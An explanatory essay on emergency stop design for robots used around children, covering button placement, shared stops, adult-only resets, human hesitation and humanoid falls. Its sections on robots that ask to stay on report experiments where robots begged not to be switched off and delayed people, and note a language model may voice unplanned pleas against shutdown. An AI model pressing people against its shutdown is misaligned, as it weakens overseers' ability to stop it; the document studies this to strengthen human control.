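
Two red stop buttons that look identical can take quite different amounts of force to press. A designer should look up the force in the manufacturer's data sheet and check that the weakest child who might have to press the button can push that hard.

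A button on the robot draws a child towards the danger, and it can also conflict with the rules of the session. In *Dancing with a Robot* (2025), children moved freely near a robot arm, but adults stopped them from touching it, and one venue also had a rope barrier. To press a stop button on that arm, the children would have had to break the rule against touching it. ISO nevertheless requires at least one permanent stop on the machine if the others are wireless or detachable, so the robot still needs one, mainly for adults.

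How a stop button is connected matters as much as where it is. Voltbro's emergency plug is a short wire that completes a circuit. If somebody pulls it out, the motors switch off and the robot beeps. The same should happen if the wire works loose, which is the right way for a stop to fail. On a classroom robot arm from another maker, VEX, the stop switch works only after someone has written code for it. VEX's *industrial robotic safety* warns that the switch is a simulation, not a safety-rated stop. Programming it is a good exercise, but a mistake in a pupil's code would leave the class with a stop that does nothing, and they might not find out until they need it.

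A wall button stays in one place, so children can learn where it is. A cable can connect the button to a robot arm bolted to a table. A robot that drives around needs a radio link, so its wall button can fail in the same ways as a handheld one.

Pull cords are underrated for this purpose because a single cord along a wall serves a whole row of children, and a child who stumbles against it will probably stop the robot too. Specialists from the sensor maker Sick explain in Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024) that the switch must detect a slack or broken cord. A loose cord can also strangle a small child, so it has to be taut and out of reach of cots and climbing furniture. A push bar avoids this risk and needs no grip, since a person works it by leaning on it.

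A floor mat set for adults' weight may not respond to a small child. The average three-year-old girl in Taiwan weighs 16 kilograms, and the lightest 5% weigh 13 or less. A mat around the robot usually serves as a protective stop, because it halts the robot when a child walks up, whether or not the child wants it to stop. This is valuable, but a child on the other side of the room can't use the mat to stop the robot.

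A wireless button is the best choice for a teacher because it moves with its user, but its link has to be dependable. According to the Sick specialists, the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 requires the system to monitor the link, warn the operator as the signal worsens, and stop the machine if the link is lost for too long. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes early tests in which a robot went out of range just before a stop command arrived, and its motor controller kept carrying out the previous command. The team added a timer that shut down the motors after one second without a signal.

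Stopping the robot whenever a wireless button loses its link protects children, but it causes frequent interruptions if every child has a button. If each link drops once in ten hours, 20 links will stop the robot every half hour on average, even if no child presses anything.

The incident at the restaurant in Cupertino shows the problem with using a phone app to stop a robot. A worker held the dancing robot back by the neck while using a phone to switch it off, according to ThePrint. Boran argues in *The robot didn’t go rogue* that turning a robot off should be obvious, immediate and practised by staff, and shouldn't depend on one employee's phone. Engineers interviewed by Control Design disagree about whether a touchscreen can count as an emergency stop. Those from Sick rule it out because the standard requires a mechanical action that directly opens an electrical contact. Rebecca Stephenson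 of Gray Solutions considers it technically feasible but possibly not compliant, and Luiz Shida of IDEC accepts remote triggers as a supplement to a proper stop. An app is acceptable for pausing a robot near children, but it is a poor choice for anything urgent.

A spoken command suits children in that it needs no reach or strength, but speech software tends to make more mistakes with young children than with adults. A frightened child may also scream instead of saying the right word, and children often shout "stop" at each other. Voice is also not on the Sick specialists' list of accepted devices. A robot should still pause when it hears "stop", since an unnecessary pause does little harm. Children should also learn to shout "stop" to the nearest adult, who will understand a scream too.

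A reasonable set of stops for most classrooms would be a button on the robot, a button the teacher wears, and shared buttons or a cord at child height, so that every child is within a step or two of a stop.

### A child with a motor disability

The standard devices are designed for people who can walk to them and push. *Human-centered design and early evaluation of an interface* (2025) describes a nine-year-old boy who couldn't use most of them. He has cerebral palsy, doesn't speak and uses a powered wheelchair. He can lift his left arm only to his chest and can't extend it or grasp with that hand without help. He can raise his right arm to face height and hold a crayon in that hand. Slight tremors make small controls hard for him to use.

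A spoken command is no use to this boy. He could perhaps reach a wall button at 0.75 metres if his wheelchair fitted beside it, but manoeuvring takes time. His wheelchair could set off a floor mat by accident, or he might struggle to reach the mat when he needed it. The best option is probably one large switch that he can press with a fist or forearm, fixed to the right side of his wheelchair below face height.

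The researchers were designing controls for him to drive a robot, but their results are also useful for designing a stop. He struggled with the small buttons on a game controller, so they gave him large adaptive buttons and joysticks. These needed a separate table, which kept him from moving around. He did best with a tablet. His therapist rated the effort of using the first set of controls at five on a scale where seven is the most difficult, and the final tablet version at two.

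A tablet is suitable for driving the robot but not for stopping it in an emergency, so he would also need one physical switch, always in the same place. Pressing it should take more force than his tremor produces but less than he can comfortably apply. His therapist can find this range by trying several switches with him. If the two forces are close together, a switch that needs less force is better, even though it will cause more needless stops.

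Some children can't work any switch quickly. Such a child needs either an adult who has a stop and whose only job is to watch the robot near that child, or a robot that is harmless without a stop.

### Which robot the button stops

Suppose two identical robots are tidying a playroom and one starts pushing a shelf towards a girl. Her father hits the nearest red button, but it stops the other robot. He may need a second or two to realize what happened, and he might well think the button is broken.

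By default, ISO requires each stop's span of control, the machinery it halts, to cover the whole machine. A designer may divide the machinery into several spans if stopping everything would create new hazards or needlessly affect production. In that case, people must be able to see at each device what it stops and easily connect it with the hazard, and pressing it must not increase the danger anywhere or prevent another stop from working.

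The best rule near children is that any emergency stop button stops every robot in the room, so a child can't press the wrong one. The lost production hardly matters in a playroom. The exception is a robot that becomes more dangerous when it stops, for instance by falling over, but such a robot doesn't belong in a room with children.

Emergency stops that each halt only one robot can work among adults with assigned roles. In the dance workshop, when someone pressed the stop for one robot arm, the second kept moving, and its dancer and button holder glanced over without concern. This was fine because each arm had its own dancer and its own person on the stop. Children who wander from one robot to another aren't paired with a robot and a button holder in this way.

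Where each robot must have its own stop button, the robots should at least look different. One could have a blue shell and a blue frame on the wall around its button, which would stay red on a yellow background. A light on the robot could also flash when somebody presses its button, so the person knows at once which robot received the command.

Portable stop buttons also cause confusion. A teacher who carries one into the next classroom may have a stop for a robot she has left behind, and a button left on a shelf after the session may look active when it isn't. ISO requires at least one measure against this, such as a light on active devices, a cover over inactive ones or proper storage. Near children, a light is the most useful because it shows whether the button is active even if nobody has put it away.

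### Twenty children with a button each

Suppose 20 children each have a stop button, and each has a 10% chance of pressing it in time when the robot becomes dangerous. If the children act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one stops the robot is about 88%.

Now suppose that each child also presses needlessly once in 200 minutes. Together they stop the robot once every 10 minutes.

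| Children with a button | Chance that someone presses in time | Average time between needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 200 minutes |
| 5 | 41% | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 65% | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 88% | 10 minutes |

Each new button adds the same number of needless stops but less protection than the one before. The first adds ten percentage points to the chance of stopping the robot, and the twentieth adds just over one. One attentive adult with a 60% chance of pressing in time is about as likely to stop the robot as nine of these children together.

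Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the robot becomes dangerous and how badly it could hurt someone. If a danger that a stop could avert arises once in 1,000 hours of operation, 20 buttons would cause 6,000 needless stops and prevent 0.88 injuries. At two minutes per stop, that is 200 hours of waiting, or nearly 230 hours per injury prevented. Most parents would accept that much waiting to save a child's finger, but few teachers would accept it to prevent a bruise. However many buttons there are, a robot that could take off a finger every 1,000 hours shouldn't be in a classroom, which weakens the case for giving each child a button.

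The 88% is also probably too high, because children in the same room don't act independently. They watch the same robot, and if one child thinks a kick is part of the show, the others probably will too. The robot's body may block the view of half the class. Children also look to each other and to the teacher before deciding that something is wrong. And if all 20 buttons use one radio receiver, a fault in it disables them all.

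The 88% figure assumes that the children react independently. Suppose instead that in half of all cases no child recognises the danger, and that in the other half each child has a 20% chance of pressing in time. The average per child is still 10%, but the chance that someone presses falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^20), or about 49%. If the children all reacted identically, the chance would be 10%, the same as with one button. It could be higher than 88% if the children faced different ways and each noticed dangers that the others missed, but a class watching a robot perform tends to see it from the same side. For a kick from half a metre away, the chance is close to zero however many buttons there are.

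Needless presses aren't independent either. For example, one child presses for fun and four more copy her within a few seconds. The extra presses add no delay, because the robot has already stopped.

Shared buttons offer a much better balance between timely stops and needless ones. If children have to reach for a button on the wall, each child's chance of pressing it in time perhaps falls to 8%, but they no longer rest their fingers on it, and needless presses fall to one per child in 1,000 minutes. The chance that at least one child stops the robot in time is then 81%, and a needless stop occurs every 50 minutes. These values are guesses, and a school should replace them with counts from its own trial sessions. Still, the example shows why a designer should give every child access to a stop before considering a separate button for each.

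### Play presses, spoiled sessions and relaxed adults

Children who press the button for fun may mainly want a reaction. During one test, the boy with cerebral palsy repeatedly used the robot to push a cup off a table. His therapist pretended to be outraged, and he made laughing noises. The researchers came to see such mischief as a useful part of therapy. A stop that freezes a large machine and brings adults running is even funnier to a child. A pause button or another control that does something amusing can give children another way to get a reaction. The emergency stop can then be dull, with no siren or funny noise. Children will still sometimes press it in play, but the shared buttons keep the number of these presses tolerable.

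Needless stops can also spoil a session, particularly if the most cautious person in the room decides when it ends. In one of the workshop's dances, the robot's arm brushed a dancer's back while the woman in charge of the stop button held her hand over it. She was uncomfortable but didn't press it because she judged that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. The dancer later described part of that improvisation as one of the nicest moments with the robot. If everyone watching had had a button, somebody might well have stopped the dance. One participant said afterwards that three people would have three different "stopping points", and the team discussed whether an expert in robotics or in dance should hold the button.

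This objection is serious for adult professionals who choose their own risks, but much weaker for children, who haven't chosen the risk and often can't judge it. If a parent thinks that a robot's arm is too close to a child's face, the robot should stop even if its operator disagrees. Frequent stops may even be useful. The workshop's arms froze whenever the dancers moved them too fast, which frustrated the dancers, but they learned to move the arms more slowly and carefully.

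Another objection is that a button makes a child responsible for safety. A six-year-old who doesn't press it in time may feel guilty when a friend gets hurt, and an adult may even say that she should have pressed it. Children should therefore be able to stop the robot without having a duty to do so. The designer should assume that no child will ever press the button, and treat any stop by a child as extra protection. Adults should tell children that the grown-ups are in charge of keeping everyone safe.

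A supervisor who expects 20 children with buttons to react may look away more often. The same rule deals with this problem, because when the safety plan does not rely on the children's buttons, the adult's job is as demanding as before. A named person should also have this job, as in the dance workshop, where the button holder kept her hand over the button and her eyes on the arm. Giving everyone a stop works best in addition to having that person.

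### Anyone may stop the robot, but only a trained adult may reset it

Most of the trouble that extra stop buttons could cause comes from restarting the robot. If a child can both stop and restart it, playing with the button becomes dangerous, because another child may have walked up to the arm while it was still. The usual remedy is to let anyone stop the robot but allow only a trained adult to reset it.

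The button alone can't enforce this. ISO specifies that a person resets a stop by releasing the device, usually with a twist, and a child who can push a button can often twist it too. But the reset doesn't restart the robot, so the designer can add a step between the reset and the start command and reserve it for adults. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a factory humanoid that can't move after an emergency stop until the operator releases the button and acknowledges the stop on a control panel.

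Near children, that panel should require a key or a code. Taking a few seconds longer to reset the robot harms nobody, unlike a delay in stopping it. The key shouldn't be on the stop button itself. ISO discourages buttons that unlock with a key, and IDEC explains that someone who hits the button while the key is in it can injure their hand.

Before releasing the stop, the adult has to find out why somebody pressed it, and ISO requires the machine's instructions to say so. If the room has several buttons, she first needs to know which one was pressed, and the child may already have twisted it back. The panel should therefore record which button was pressed and when. She can then ask the child what he saw, check that nobody is within reach of the robot and restart it. If he just wanted to see what would happen, only two minutes have been lost.

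IDEC also describes a stronger arrangement for several people working on a machine at once. Each person puts a personal padlock on the pressed button, and nobody can restart the machine until they have all removed their locks. A teacher and a technician could do the same while freeing a toy from a robot's arm.

Restricting who can reset the robot has drawbacks. If the only trained adult has left the room, the robot stays where it is, and at home a parent has to learn the procedure before the robot arrives. Both are acceptable as long as the stopped robot is harmless. But if it has stopped with a child's hand in its grip, nobody should have to wait for the adult with the code. The release for a trapped hand must therefore be separate from the reset, and everyone present should be able to use it.

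## Whether children and adults will press the button

An emergency stop within reach protects people only if someone presses it. That person has to notice what the robot is doing, judge it abnormal, feel allowed to intervene, find the device and press it properly. Children and adults fail at these steps in different ways.

| Step | How it fails in a child | How it fails in an adult |
|---|---|---|
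| Notice | She watches the robot's face and misses its arm | He is looking at another child, or at his phone |
| Judge it abnormal | She takes a kick for part of the show | He assumes that the operator planned it |
| Feel entitled to act | She waits for a grown-up, or fears a scolding | He doesn't want to spoil the show or look foolish |
| Find the device | She runs away from the robot, and from the button on it | Nobody has told him where it is |
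| Press it | She taps it like a touchscreen | He presses, isn't sure that it worked, and hesitates |

If an adult has a 90% chance of completing each of the five steps in time, and the steps are independent, the chance of a timely press is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If he feels entitled to act only half the time, it falls to 33%. Firmly telling him that he may stop the robot would nearly double that chance if it brought this step back to 90%. Giving him a button he could always find would raise it only to 36%.

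Researchers can't expose children to a dangerous robot to see who presses the stop button, so the evidence comes from adults or from children with harmless robots. Each experiment covers only some of the steps involved in stopping a robot.

### Seventeen seconds in a dance workshop

The most detailed record of a real button press comes from the dance workshops that Benford and colleagues ran with four professional dancers and eight researchers. The group met five times, for three days each time. In the improvisations, one dancer guided a robot arm by hand while a second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. In addition to the people holding the buttons, a software controller sat at a nearby computer. A 40-second video of the near miss on the cushions shows what people did before the button was pressed.

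| Time | The robot arm | The people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Moves during a test | The dancer leans back, prostheses off. The button holder watches the arm with her hand over the button |
| 12 s | Its end moves lower | The button holder shifts her gaze to follow it. The software controller looks up from his screen |
| 20 s | Keeps moving | The dancer draws both arms in and glances at the button holder. The controller makes a worried noise and stands up |
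| 27 s | Reaches its highest point and turns quickly towards the dancer's legs | |
| 29 s | Comes close to the dancer's left thigh, then freezes with a loud clunk | The button holder presses and says "sorry" |
| 34 s | Stays still | An onlooker remarks that it was very close |

The first people shifted their gaze 17 seconds before the button press, and the dancer drew back nine seconds before it, but nobody voiced concern. The arm turned towards the dancer only two seconds before the press. Someone who watches only the machine may therefore get much less warning than someone who also treats a flinch or a worried glance as a reason to stop. Near children, the person with the stop button should stand to one side, where both the robot and the children's faces are in view.

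This button holder had a clear job, kept a hand over the button and had colleagues who had agreed when to use it. She still worried about ending something a dancer was enjoying, briefly thought she hadn't pressed the button properly, and apologised for a press that was plainly right. A parent who has wandered into a museum show has none of these advantages.

The dancer pointed out afterwards that someone who is resting isn't ready for risk in the way a performer is. The same is true of children who are waiting for a turn or putting their shoes on. The museum in Xiangyang said its robot was rehearsing when it kicked the girl. Someone should therefore watch the robot whenever it has power, including during tests and tidying up.

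One press can't show how often button holders act in time, and the researchers chose this clip because it illustrated their theme. The clip is good evidence that trouble can show in people's bodies first, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often that happens.

### How close adults let a robot come

The 41 participants in *CALM* had most of the steps done for them, because they sat with a mouse button within reach, had a practice trial, and had one task: to stop a humanoid robot when its approach made them uncomfortable. They were 18 to 44 years old and came from a university community. The robot was 1.18 metres tall, weighed about 30 kilograms and walked straight at them from 3.5 metres away at 0.4 metres per second. Each person completed eight trials, which covered four positions of the robot's arms in both a narrow and a wide room.

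With the robot's arms down, people stopped it at an average distance of 62 centimetres in the narrow room and 66 in the wide one. With its arms straight out, they stopped it at about 98 centimetres in both rooms. The distance varied a lot from person to person. For 80% of people not to press the button, the robot would have had to stop 88 centimetres away with its arms down and 147 centimetres away with them straight out.

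These distances are measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so they don't account for the reach of the robot's arms. The outstretched hands reached 45 centimetres further forward, but people stopped the robot only 31 to 36 centimetres farther away. On average, they let the nearest part of the robot come 9 to 14 centimetres closer than when its arms were down. Anyone watching a robot near a child should therefore judge the gap from the nearest hand or foot.

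Unease also didn't reliably lead to earlier presses. Of the 41 participants, 36 felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room, and comfort ratings were slightly lower there, but the researchers detected no change in stopping distance. A teacher who waits to press until she feels uncomfortable may wait too long. A fixed rule, such as pausing the robot whenever a child crosses a marked line, is easier to follow.

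The experiment measured comfort with a robot that participants had little reason to fear. In an emergency, people might press the button sooner because they are frightened, or later because nobody has told them to. Children might also behave differently, partly because this robot is taller than most five-year-olds.

### Robots that ask to stay on

A robot that objects to being switched off can make people hesitate, even when they have permission. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 85 adults, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid. A voice from a loudspeaker then said they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

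Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off took an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. In the extra 5.3 seconds, a robot rolling at half a metre per second would travel more than two and a half metres. Among the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it, six didn't want to act against its will and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

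Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, only 36 managed it at the first attempt and 11 needed help, although the experimenter had shown them how the button worked. Participants had to hold the button down, because a short press only made the robot give a status report. An emergency stop shouldn't have a second function like this, but the result also shows how little people can learn from a quick explanation.

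*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reports longer delays. Adults played a colour-guessing game with a 38-centimetre robot and then had to turn it off with a dial, believing that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. Every robot pleaded to be left on, and all 38 people in the analysis turned it off. The eight who had played with a clever, agreeable robot took an average of 34.5 seconds, compared with 11.8 seconds for the 11 who had played with an unhelpful, less agreeable one. Bartneck and colleagues urge great care in interpreting results from such small groups.

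The two experiments gave different results on friendliness. Horstmann and colleagues found that people were no more likely to leave a chatty, joking robot on than a businesslike one. People delayed longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a businesslike robot pleaded, perhaps because they didn't expect it to. A friendly manner may therefore do little harm by itself, but designers have good reason to rule out pleading.

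What people see after pressing the button may affect whether they press it again. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm after sorting screws beside it. When the motors all lost power at once and the arm collapsed, 17 of 20 students described this in terms of death. When the arm first folded slowly inwards, three of 20 described it negatively, and most said that it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. The study didn't measure hesitation, but a child who thinks she has killed the robot may not want to press the button again. A slow fold is a kind way to end a session, but an emergency stop can't wait for one, so children should see a sudden stop, with an explanation, before they need to cause one.

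All three experiments tested only adults, and nobody was in danger. A father whose daughter's hair is caught in a gripper won't consider the robot's feelings. A plea from the robot is more likely to matter a few seconds earlier, when the arm is a little too close and he isn't sure whether to stop it.

Children may well feel a similar reluctance. *Punishable AI* (Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which adults put a robot in a closet in front of children. All the children thought it was fair to put a broom in a closet, but only 46% thought it was fair to do this to the robot. These answers are about fairness, though, and a child may still do something they think is unfair.

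### When children go along with a robot

A child who thinks something is wrong also has to trust her own judgement while the robot carries on as normal. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, asked 43 children aged seven to nine which of three lines matched a fourth. 21 children answered alone, and 22 sat with three small humanoid robots that answered first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the robots all gave the same wrong answer. In those rounds, the children with robots made more mistakes than the children who answered alone, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer.

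The 74% figure is the share of the children's mistakes that matched the robots' answer, not the share of all rounds. Each round had two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. The effect is real but moderate, and it may partly reflect the authority of the adult who introduced the robots.

Vollmer and colleagues also tested 60 adults, who didn't follow the robots but did follow three people giving wrong answers. The influence of other people may matter more for a parent at a show. If everyone around him is laughing and filming, he may decide that a robot walking towards the front row is nothing to worry about.

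In a newer experiment, a robot had less influence on older children. In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 children aged nine to 14 played a miming game in groups of four with one robot. When the robot mimed an action oddly, such as raising one arm slowly to celebrate, the children tended to copy each other instead. They copied the robot more often when the children who moved first did so. The children were in a project that taught them to program the robot, which may have made them less impressed by it, but their age or the presence of only one robot could also explain the difference. The influence of the children who moved first suggests that one person stepping back or pressing the button may prompt others to act.

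Good behaviour can also lead people to trust a robot more than they should. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025), 58 children watched a robot share LEGO bricks and another 58 watched it keep them. When the children then played with the robot, the average cooperation rate was 0.81 in the first group and 0.36 in the second. Past behaviour is a sensible way to judge people, but a robot's record of sharing doesn't show whether its brake works.

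Children who can tell that a robot is failing may not say so. In *Calling for Backup*, Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) left 59 children aged eight to ten, one at a time, with a small talking robot. The robot told each child to ask it to call the researcher, then replied up to three times that it didn't understand. At first, most children repeated or reworded the request. After the second failure, many more fell silent or looked for the researcher, and the children took longer to respond with each failure.

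Some children had also met a robot that interrupted their answers with a new question. Of the 25 whose reactions the researchers analysed, 21 dropped what they were saying and answered the new question, and two carried on with their original answer. The failures did not measurably change the children's ratings of the robot, including how much they trusted it. Parreira and colleagues studied harmless errors, and children might respond faster to a frightening one. But a child may not call out to an adult when something goes wrong.

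### How a child refuses without a button

A child may also refuse by falling silent, looking for an adult, turning away, hiding behind a parent, freezing or crying, especially if she is too young to explain herself or doesn't speak. In *Fight-or-Flight*, Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin (2018) propose that robots should recognise instinctive reactions as a backup to their own safety systems. They asked five adult designers to imagine robots behaving dangerously, and the designers expected to kick a robot vacuum cleaner, run from a car and scream at a large humanoid. The imagined reactions of five adults are weak evidence, and many children's reactions are harder to detect than a kick, so for now noticing them is mainly a job for adults.

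*UNICEF Guidance on AI for Children* (Lemaignan, Newbutt and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-week study in June 2021 at a school for autistic children in England. The team kept Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid robot with light, yielding arms, in a corridor where about 50 pupils aged 13 to 16 could visit it when they liked. The researcher on site and the school's staff were trained to recognise distress. The team also met teachers every day to ask about problems and adjust its approach.

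Two pupils clearly rejected the robot. One came into school by a different door to avoid seeing it, and staff learned that the pupil feared any digital technology that didn't work properly. The other, whose classroom was next to the robot, repeatedly called it stupid and asked when it was going. The researchers offered several times to interrupt the study, but the school insisted on continuing. The second pupil's teacher reported that he was spending more time in class and was more engaged in learning. This may be a benefit, but the robot stood in the corridor where he used to spend much of his time, so he may also have been avoiding it.

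Neither pupil was in physical danger or would have appeared in a count of button presses. Without the teachers, the researchers might have recorded only that two children didn't use the robot. Lemaignan and colleagues didn't test how much distress the trained staff noticed or missed, so the study is better evidence for the method than for any particular success rate.

How quickly an adult should act depends on whether the robot could touch the child.

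| What the child does | What else it might mean | What the adult should do |
|---|---|---|
| Screams, cries or pushes at a robot within reach | Excitement, or a quarrel with a friend | Press the emergency stop, then find out |
| Freezes as the robot comes towards her | Fascination | Press the emergency stop if it could soon reach her; otherwise pause it |
| Turns away, covers her ears or hides | Noise, boredom or tiredness | Pause the robot and let her leave |
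| Falls silent or looks around for an adult | She is thinking | Go to her, and pause the robot if she doesn't relax |
| Avoids the room or asks when the robot will go | A dislike of all gadgets | Keep the robot away from her and talk to her teacher |

Freezing is the hardest of these signs to read, because an interested child also stands still. The girl in Xiangyang didn't move before the robot kicked her, but that doesn't show whether she was afraid. When a robot is about to come within reach of a child who isn't moving away, the adult doesn't need to know whether the child is afraid before stopping the robot.

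Signs of distress also differ between children. One autistic pupil may cover his ears every day at lunch, while another goes still when he is overwhelmed. Before the first session, a parent or teacher who knows each child should describe how that child shows distress, and whoever holds the emergency stop should have those notes. If one child refuses to take part, the session can continue for the others as long as she can go somewhere the robot can't reach.

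### A watcher with no other job

At every session, one adult should hold the emergency stop and have no other task, such as teaching, filming or handing out materials. The watcher shouldn't drive the robot either, because operators can be slow to notice their own mistakes. If she has to help a child who feels sick, she pauses the robot first. When two adults swap, the first keeps the job until the second has the device in her hand and says so aloud.

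If only one adult is home, that person shouldn't count as watching the robot while cooking dinner. When nobody is free to watch, the robot should stay off or be harmless even if nobody presses the stop button.

### Rehearsing the press

Each session should begin with a real press of the stop button. The watcher starts the robot on a slow movement with nobody in reach, says that she is going to stop it, and presses the button. Everyone sees how suddenly the robot halts and hears any noise it makes. She then tells the children that anyone may do this if they are worried, that they won't be in trouble, and that an adult can start the robot again afterwards. The last point matters because a child may believe, like the adults in Bartneck's experiment, that switching a robot off destroys it.

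The children should then practise too. At the first session, each child can press the button once, with an adult restarting the robot between turns. At 15 seconds a turn, this takes five minutes for a class of 20. At later sessions, one child can press the button at the start, which takes less than a minute. A child who finds the sudden halt frightening can watch from further away or practise on a button that isn't connected. Children should also rehearse backing away and calling an adult, since many will do that first.

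Adults need a less predictable drill. With no children present, a colleague gives a signal at a random moment, and someone times how quickly the watcher can press the button. After ten attempts, the slowest time is a better guide than the average, because a single slow press could leave a child hurt. Even that time is probably too optimistic, since she knows a signal is coming. Substitute teachers and visiting parents who will hold the stop need the same practice.

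None of these experiments tested whether drills make people press faster or more often. The case for drills is that people had difficulty with a button they had seen but never used, that one button holder wasn't sure she had pressed hers, and that drills are cheap.

### Thanking people who press for nothing

An adult should thank anyone who presses the button, whether or not there was any danger, and then ask what they saw. A boy who says the arm looked too close to his friend has given useful information, even if the arm was never going to touch her. If the adult sighs at him instead, the whole class learns to wait until they are more certain, and next time they may not have time to wait.

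Thanking children for pressing the button could encourage them to press it for fun, so the thanks should be short and calm. A child who keeps pressing it for fun can be given the job of making the opening press. Adults should still treat that child's next press as a real attempt to stop the robot.

Watchers need the same treatment from their employers. A museum that counts needless stops against its staff, or lets the presenter joke about those stops in front of an audience, teaches them to wait before pressing the button. A manager should worry more about a watcher who has never pressed the button in months of shows, because she may be hesitating too long.

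### A robot that never objects

Designers should remove anything a robot might say or do to discourage people from stopping it, including pleas, expressions of fear, sad faces, and jokes about dying or going into the dark. They should also remove gentler pressure, such as asking a child for one more game as she reaches for the button. The robot should fall silent when someone presses the emergency stop, though it can say just "okay" when someone asks for a pause.

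A scripted robot is easy to check because someone can read every line. If a language model writes the robot's speech during the session, it may produce an unplanned plea not to be switched off, especially after a child has asked whether being switched off hurts. Instructing the model not to object is worthwhile but isn't enough. The stop should also cut off the loudspeaker directly, so that the child who pressed it can't hear any objection the model produces.

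Some children will become attached even to a robot that never pleads. One girl at the English school loved visiting Pepper and told her father that she was sad when it left. A child like her may be reluctant to stop a favourite robot even after a drill, which is another reason to make the watcher responsible for pressing the button.

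## Stopping a robot that balances, grips or carries

Telling children to press the stop whenever they are worried is good advice only if the stop can't hurt them. Stopping a four-wheeled delivery robot rarely hurts anyone, because its weight rests low between its wheels, so it stays upright without power and at worst rolls on a little. A two-legged robot stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting the power makes its ankles, knees and hips give way, and it tends to fall in the direction it was already moving.

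People are most likely to press a stop when the robot is moving towards a child. If a humanoid is walking up to a girl and her teacher presses a button that cuts its power, the robot stops walking but also loses its balance and can fall on her.

Needless presses add to the risk. In the earlier example of a classroom with shared buttons, somebody stopped the robot needlessly every 50 minutes. If one stop in 100 toppled it, those presses alone would cause a fall about every 83 hours of operation.

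In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) found 126 events in research papers, demonstration reports and online videos of humanoids. Falls onto people were also the most common type here, with 18 events, and another six events involved a stop or restart that went wrong. The collection covers industrial tasks and mixes very different sources, so it can't show how often a humanoid would fall on a child.

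### The energy of a falling humanoid

When a humanoid goes from standing to lying, its centre of mass drops by roughly half a metre. For a robot of 35 kilograms, about the weight of a Unitree G1, this releases:

E = mgh = 35 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 170 joules

That is about 19 times the energy of the kick in the earlier example, and 70 times the 2.4 joules that correspond to ISO's limit for a brief impact on an adult's abdomen. Even a tenth of it would be seven times the adult figure. Software cannot reduce this energy once the power is off, so the only way to lower it is to build a lighter or shorter robot.

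Whether the fall injures a child also depends on how much of that energy reaches her. A robot that brushes her shoulder on its way down passes on little, while one that pins her head against the floor may pass on a lot. The stopping distance matters too, because the average force is the energy divided by that distance. A robot falling with 170 joules exerts an average of 3,400 newtons if it stops within five centimetres, and 17,000 if it stops within one. A metal elbow also concentrates the force on a smaller area than a broad chest panel does.

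Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* that impacts with the same energy can produce very different forces. When they dropped a five-kilogram weight from one metre (49 joules), the peak force was 86.8 kilonewtons without padding and 11.2 kilonewtons through 12 millimetres of a soft material that stiffens on impact. They also had a 42-kilogram humanoid hit a punching bag with its arm, and padding lowered the highest pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. But ISO's limit for a brief impact on an adult's abdomen is about 2.8 megapascals, so even the padded arm hit far too hard for use near a child.

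A body that drops half a metre reaches 3.1 metres per second, the speed at which Paez-Granados and Billard's service robot hit a child dummy. Their robot had a different weight and shape from a humanoid, so their injury estimates don't carry over, but a fall at that speed is clearly more than a bump. If a humanoid's legs fold, the half-metre drop takes about a third of a second. A stiff robot 1.3 metres tall that starts five degrees off balance takes just over a second to topple. A toddler won't get out of the way in either case. The distance between children and a standing humanoid should therefore be greater than the robot's full height with its arms raised, plus a stumbling step or two.

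Teaching robots to limit damage to themselves when they fall may not protect bystanders. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the control method in *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the peak contact force by 68% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. But it is designed to protect the robot's head and hands, partly by turning the body and throwing out an arm, which could hit a child. It also needs power, so it can't help after a category 0 stop.

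Seating the robot is a much simpler solution. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) describes a therapy robot that sits opposite the child, so it is unlikely to fall. A seated robot can still talk, wave and hand over toys.

### Would the robot survive a stop at this instant?

The other option is a stop button that starts a movement instead of cutting the power. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a stop hands control to a separate program called a fallback controller. This program moves the robot into a fixed upright pose, with both feet on the ground and the arms in a default position.

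This doesn't work from everywhere. A robot with its hands under a shelf may hit the shelf on the way to that pose, and one that is already tipping may fall. Sun and colleagues therefore ask of every instant: "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" They express the answer as a probability:

V(x) = P(the robot reaches the upright pose in time, without a fall, a collision or an overextended joint, if the stop begins in state x)

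The state x describes the robot's posture and movement at a given instant. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least as high as a threshold the designer chooses. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine as complicated as a humanoid, so the researchers trained a neural network, which they call a monitor, to estimate it.

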